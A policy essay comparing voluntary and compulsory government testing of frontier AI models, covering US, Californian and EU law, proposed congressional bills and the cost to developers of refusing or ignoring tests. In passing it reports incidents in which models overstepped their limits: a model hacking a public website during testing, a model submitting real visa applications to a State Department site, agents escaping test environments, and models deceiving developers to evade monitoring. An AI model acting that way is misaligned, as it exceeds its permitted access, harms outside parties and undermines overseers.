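Supporters of voluntary testing argue that a company gives a trusted partner access it would never give an inspector. Testers have received models without safeguards, explanations of how the safeguards work, and permission to question staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents can do no more than one with none, and needs access to people above all. Legally requiring a company to hand over documents is easier than making an engineer explain which ones matter.

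Preparing for an outside review can also uncover problems before the reviewers start. Anthropic's first search for incidents missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Its staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, and found the fourth break-in there.

But the argument understates what compulsion can do. Bank supervisors and drug regulators obtain a lot of confidential information by law, and many of the people they regulate still talk to them frankly. A law could require a developer to provide a model without safeguards, keep exact copies and pay for the computing. Cooperation is more clearly better for speed and informal help, such as the exchange that led OpenAI to fix two flaws in a day. A legal right to access would not prevent such help, though it might make a company's lawyers more careful about what engineers say.

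Secrecy makes it hard to judge how well testers use their access under the voluntary system. The public can see that testers found some faults and that developers fixed some of them, but not how many others the testers reported or how often a developer chose not to fix one. The public record could look much the same whether CAISI had found serious faults in half its evaluations or almost none at all.

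The July incident produced perhaps the most detailed public account of any government test of an AI model, with reports from both the tester and the developer. Part of it took place on a public website, where a maintainer had already seen the malicious code. If Mythos 5 had behaved the same way on a sealed network, the institute could have kept the incident private, though it might still have published everything.

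## What voluntary means when a company refuses or fails a test

A developer can legally refuse to let CAISI or UK AISI test a model under American and British law, but refusing can still have serious consequences for the company. Hess (2026) noted in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that when the White House framework was nearly finished in July 2026, it was unclear whether the framework was really voluntary.

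How voluntary a test is depends on what happens to a company that declines it, and what happens to a company that takes it, gets a bad result and releases the model anyway. The test is completely voluntary if neither choice has consequences, and completely compulsory if the law forbids both. A law could also forbid only the first, by making every developer hand over its models but leaving it free to ignore the findings.

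### What refusing and ignoring cost

In the earlier worked example, a strict review cost the company roughly $550 million in delayed revenue and saved it roughly $140 million in expected losses. The company would therefore decline the review unless declining cost it more than about $410 million.

The company in this example would refuse the test if it could, but it would act on a bad result even if no law required it to. On the example's assumptions, a model that fails the strict review has about a 14% chance of being seriously flawed. If the flaw would cost the company $10 billion, releasing the model anyway would cost it $1.4 billion on average, much more than another 30-day delay.

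If the company would bear less than about $4 billion of the $100 billion in harm that the flaw would cause society, ignoring the test result becomes cheaper than a 30-day delay. This is most likely when a stranger misuses the model and nobody can trace the damage back to it.

The table runs from the arrangements that are easiest to refuse to the hardest.

| Arrangement | If a company declines | If it releases a model after a bad result |
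|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No penalty | No penalty |
| CAISI and UK AISI agreements | It loses the testers' help | No penalty from the testers |
| June 2026 order | No penalty in the order; perhaps a disadvantage in contracting | Nothing in the order |
| California's SB 53 | No penalty, but it must publish its own risk assessment | Legal, if it follows its own published rules and doesn't mislead the public |
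| EU AI Act | Possible fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue | Possible fines, or an order to withdraw the model |
| A licensing law | It can't legally release the model | It can't legally release the model |

Microsoft and Amazon attended the accord's signing in September but declined to sign, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). Neither company seems to have suffered for refusing.

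### Contracts, publicity and lawsuits

Governments can make testing a condition of buying a model. California's governor set up a certification scheme for companies that sell AI to the state, and the law firm Ropes & Gray cites it as an example of how a rule for vendors can shape what the wider market expects. The June 2026 order does not make testing a condition of purchase. The direct sums at stake are also small for a large developer, so losing a government customer hurts mainly if other customers follow. The Pentagon contract that Anthropic won in 2025, for example, was worth up to $200 million, about a day's revenue for the company by autumn 2026.

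Testers can in principle publish a bad result. UK AISI did so with Mythos 5, but CAISI has hardly ever published one about its American partners, whose permission it needs for the next test.

Both questions could matter in court. Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary schemes with many participants tend to become a standard of care, the level of caution that courts expect. A company that skipped a test its competitors took might then look negligent. Courts can also require more than an industry's usual practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tug owner liable for barges lost in a storm because its two tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though few tug owners supplied radios.

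A company that released a model after a bad test result would be easier to sue, because the result would show that the company knew of the danger. But the injured person would have to obtain the result, which may be classified. No public lawsuit has yet depended on a government test of a frontier model.

Insurers could require testing before they cover a developer, as the nuclear industry's insurer requires INPO membership. But the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large American insurers had asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks from business policies.

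### State law

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. When they release a frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and say to what extent outside evaluators took part. A developer may therefore refuse every outside test, as long as it discloses that no outside evaluators took part.

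The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned in less than eight minutes in the third quarter. The law's larger weakness is that each developer writes the framework it must follow, so a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

An early dispute showed how much depends on the wording of a company's safety framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework called for in models with high hacking ability. Fortune reported that OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said this model didn't need the safeguards. There is no public record of a fine.

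SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. California officials said the Hugging Face hack fell below the reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The law counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. A draft federal bill in June would have dropped the requirement of actual harm, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. But that draft left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, which SB 53 covers.

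New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It takes effect in January 2027, so nobody has used it yet. The version legislators passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes that removed this ban, which was the only part of the law that dealt directly with releasing a model after a bad result.

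### European law

The EU's AI Act goes further. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand access to a model, evaluate it, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At its third-quarter rate of sales, Anthropic could face a fine of about $2 billion, well above the $410 million at which refusal stopped being profitable in the example.

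A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply with the Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they look for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, but it still has to meet the Act's requirements and show the Commission how it does so.

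GovAI reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face hack, so at least the reporting duty is in use. However, the Act doesn't require an independent outside investigation of an incident, and there is no public case of the Commission fining a frontier developer or ordering a model off the market under these powers. A company can also avoid the Act by staying out of Europe. In 2024 Meta kept new image-handling models out of the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. Staying out is expensive for a company with many European customers, but the option limits what even a compulsory test can achieve outside the country that imposes it.

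### The Super Intelligence Force's demands

The White House made its own demand in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed an incident during a model test. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It sent 20 incomplete applications, one in May and the rest in August, and the department processed none of them.

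President Trump had just created the Super Intelligence Force, four officials who coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies. The Force said companies must disclose such incidents and repair the damage. It called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but named no penalty for companies that didn't comply (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). Its leaders warned that delayed notification "will not be tolerated". At their first official meeting, on 15 October, they gave themselves 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI, and put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of building a reporting system. They discussed no new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

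The Force has little means of enforcing the demand, since it has no legal authority or budget of its own. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), companies were still deciding how, when and what to report at the end of November. But the Force's leaders have powers in their other jobs. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can demand documents and take companies to court, and he had already opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over AI agents that escaped their test environments. A company that ignored the Force would not know whether one of the Force's members would use the powers of another job to respond.

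The Force has apparently also urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software vendor's website. That could make companies more candid, as long as late or partial reports don't get the same protection.

### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI that Congress had by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

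| Bill | Who tests | A company that refuses | A company whose model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | Daily fines, in the July version | The government may block the model, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Gets no approval, so can't release the model | Gets no approval, so can't release the model |
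| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the company | Civil penalties | The commerce secretary may block the release |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act, which Rep. Lori Trahan has since revised, would have required only the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts their number at roughly five. A developer that broke this rule could have been fined up to $1 million per violation per day. A verifier that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have had 72 hours to refer the model to the commerce secretary, who could have suspended it.

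In the worked example, delay cost $18.5 million a day, so a single $1 million daily fine would not persuade that company to accept a strict review. Even the July bill's penalty for defying a suspension, up to $10 million per violation per day, was less than the new model would bring in each day. However, a court could count several violations, and wilful defiance would have been a crime. Executives probably fear prosecution more than a fine their company can afford.

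That version also set a loose pass mark. Verifiers would have judged whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it, so a company could have used optimistic sales forecasts to argue that even a very risky model should pass.

The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the three, according to Hashim and colleagues. Government evaluators would test models before the company used them internally as well as before release. The earlier test matters because a developer can run an unreleased model on its own research for months. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders, which would presumably include an attack like the one on Hugging Face. It might not cover deliberate misuse by a customer, so developers have least to lose from ignoring a test that shows a model can be misused.

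In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes the bill as a floor for state laws, with emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The commerce secretary would get that authority almost at once, but most other measures would start 18 months after passage, which would be mid-2028 if Congress passed the bill in January 2027.

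None of the three was law on 4 December. The July FRONTIER Act had been in House committees since 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), and its Republican co-leader, Jay Obernolte, had not formally joined Trahan's revision. The SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, Maloy, but its text came out only on 2 December, as a discussion draft (Targeted News Service). Unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again in the next one.

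Earlier proposals suggest how much the details could still change. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing by the Energy Department, with fines of at least $1 million a day (Legisletter, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025). In September 2026 Senate negotiators were discussing whether to let the federal government block unsafe models while overriding state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill. Hashim thinks it would arguably make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now (*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, 2026).

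### When a government punishes for other reasons

A government that can hurt a company at its discretion may use that power for purposes unrelated to safety. The clearest example is when the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after their dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance. The label keeps a supplier's products out of military work, and officials had previously associated it with foreign adversaries.

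The Pentagon had based the designation on two laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that the designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer writes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

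The two rulings can both stand because they concern separate laws. But the result is discouraging for a company deciding whether to refuse an official request. Anthropic won a ruling that the government had punished it for its views, yet it was still under a designation more than eight months after the dispute began. The appeals court's reasoning could also apply widely, because nearly every developer that updates its models can influence them.

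The designation doesn't seem to reflect a settled view that Anthropic was too dangerous to deal with. Four days after the appeals court's decision, the president signed the safety accord with Anthropic and five other companies. Michael, who had negotiated for the Pentagon in the dispute, is now building the incident reporting system.

Suppose government testers next ask Anthropic for a longer review. It may agree because it fears what officials could do, and the better test would benefit the public. But the same fear could lead it to accept requests that make the public less safe, such as requests to drop its limits on autonomous weapons or withhold a model from foreign testers.

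Officials could also offer an easy test in exchange for a cheap supply of models, unrestricted military use or political support. There is no public evidence of such a bargain, but outsiders would probably never see one under a secret framework with a secret pass mark. The NSA also has a conflict of interest because, as an intelligence agency, it may want to use the hacking abilities it is supposed to assess.

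Evaluators can also come under government scrutiny. The FTC may have good reasons to ask METR about escaped agents, since METR investigates such cases. But an evaluator that expects its candid reports to lead to a government investigation may write more cautiously or stop volunteering for the work.

A law that grants a formal power can limit its abuse. The July FRONTIER Act required the commerce secretary to give written reasons for an order suspending a model. A provisional order expired after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing at which the secretary had to justify the order, and could then appeal to the courts. The bill also made such orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would probably have stopped the government from using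 export controls for the same purpose, as it apparently did in June. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act's licensing would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If so, a licensing law with hearings and appeals could leave a developer freer than the present voluntary system does.

### The case for staying voluntary

Voluntary testing can start and change quickly. CAISI's predecessor signed its first agreements less than a year after the government announced it, whereas the July FRONTIER Act allowed 180 days just to write several of its rules. Those legal deadlines are slow when developers replace models within months. A legislature can give emergency powers immediate effect and phase in the rest, as the SAFE AI Act does, but developers would still release several generations of models before the remaining powers took effect.

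The shortage of good tests is a harder problem. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) objects that a proposed governance framework's evaluations, audits and conditions for government purchasing would rely on methods that don't yet exist. If Congress wrote today's benchmarks into law, companies would have to pass them long after the benchmarks had stopped measuring anything useful. That is a good reason not to fix the tests by statute, but a weaker reason to let companies refuse testing, because testers improve their methods by examining many models, including those whose developers would prefer to decline.

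Supporters of voluntary testing also expect companies to be more candid with testers who can't punish them. But companies can be less candid when a finding would be expensive, as Boeing's dealings with the FAA showed, and a law can protect honest reports while punishing concealment.

The argument about abuse of power has become stronger since the Pentagon dispute. A regulator that can block releases could use that power against a company whose politics the president dislikes. Hearings and courts reduce this risk only partly, because a company can lose its lead while it waits for a judge. But the government acted against Anthropic without a testing law, so keeping tests voluntary doesn't remove the risk.

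### The case for compulsion

The economic argument for a compulsory test is that it would apply to rivals too. As the worked example showed, a company may support a strict review that delays everyone even if it would refuse one that delays only itself. But American law doesn't bind every rival. A test required for sale would cover foreign models sold in the United States, but not sales elsewhere or open models distributed free from abroad.

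Compulsion also takes away a company's power to leave. The investment banks had that power, and it weakened the SEC's supervision of them. In their September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups asked for binding government standards and mandatory, independent audits. A tester that a company can't dismiss has less reason to soften a report. It can still become too friendly with the company, as happened at the FAA despite legal compulsion.

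A compulsory system can also attach a real consequence to a bad result. The voluntary system seems to work fairly well for faults that developers want to fix anyway, but it can't stop a developer that decides a dangerous model is worth releasing because other people will bear most of the harm. A regulator with the power to block releases could stop that developer, but only if the tests were good enough to justify using that power. With the strict review's error rates, six out of seven models that failed would be safe. Blocking every model that failed for months would do a lot of damage, and a regulator that feared this damage might not block any.

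Official approval could also help protect developers from liability. A developer whose model passed a compulsory test would have a better argument in court than one whose model passed a voluntary test. Makers of fully approved medical devices have a similar advantage. Congress could prevent this by stating that passing a test doesn't limit liability.

### Compulsory participation with flexible methods

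Some proposals make companies take part but leave the methods open. The EU's code of practice already works roughly like this. So would the plan defended in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece about an earlier bill by Obernolte and Trahan. The government would set the standard, licensed private verifiers would decide how to test against it, and the law would require a verifier for the most capable models. If a verifier thought a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. The piece argues for private verifiers on the grounds that the necessary tests don't exist yet.

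The July FRONTIER Act would have required each of the largest developers to "retain" a verifier. Its weak point is that companies would still have picked and presumably paid their own reviewers, much as Gujarat's plants did. The bill would also have required Congress's audit office to report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry. Randomly assigning licensed verifiers would address the problem more directly, and so would the SAFE AI Act's government evaluators, if the government could hire enough of them.

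SB 53 is a milder version of the same idea. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that regulating early risks locking in bad rules, while regulating late leaves the public exposed. California's law responds by letting companies design their own safety practices, requiring them to disclose the evidence, and giving public bodies ways to check it. That evidence could then support stronger rules. But the law lets companies decide whether outsiders test their models, and it can't produce evidence about models that no outsider has tested.

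A federal law with compulsory participation could still leave the public worse off if it replaced stronger state rules. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework proposed up to then, but thought it was harmful on balance because it would override state laws so broadly. The December bills avoid that problem.

If Congress made participation compulsory, it would have to define participation in some detail, because otherwise a developer could comply by handing over the finished product two days before launch. A short law could require a copy of the model without its safeguards, a minimum number of days for testing, enough computing power and a written reply to each serious finding, while leaving the choice of tests to the testers. Under the figures in the worked example, these requirements would be enough whenever the company stood to lose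 more than about $4 billion from the flaw, because it would then choose to fix it. If the harm would fall almost entirely on others, someone would also need the power to stop the release.
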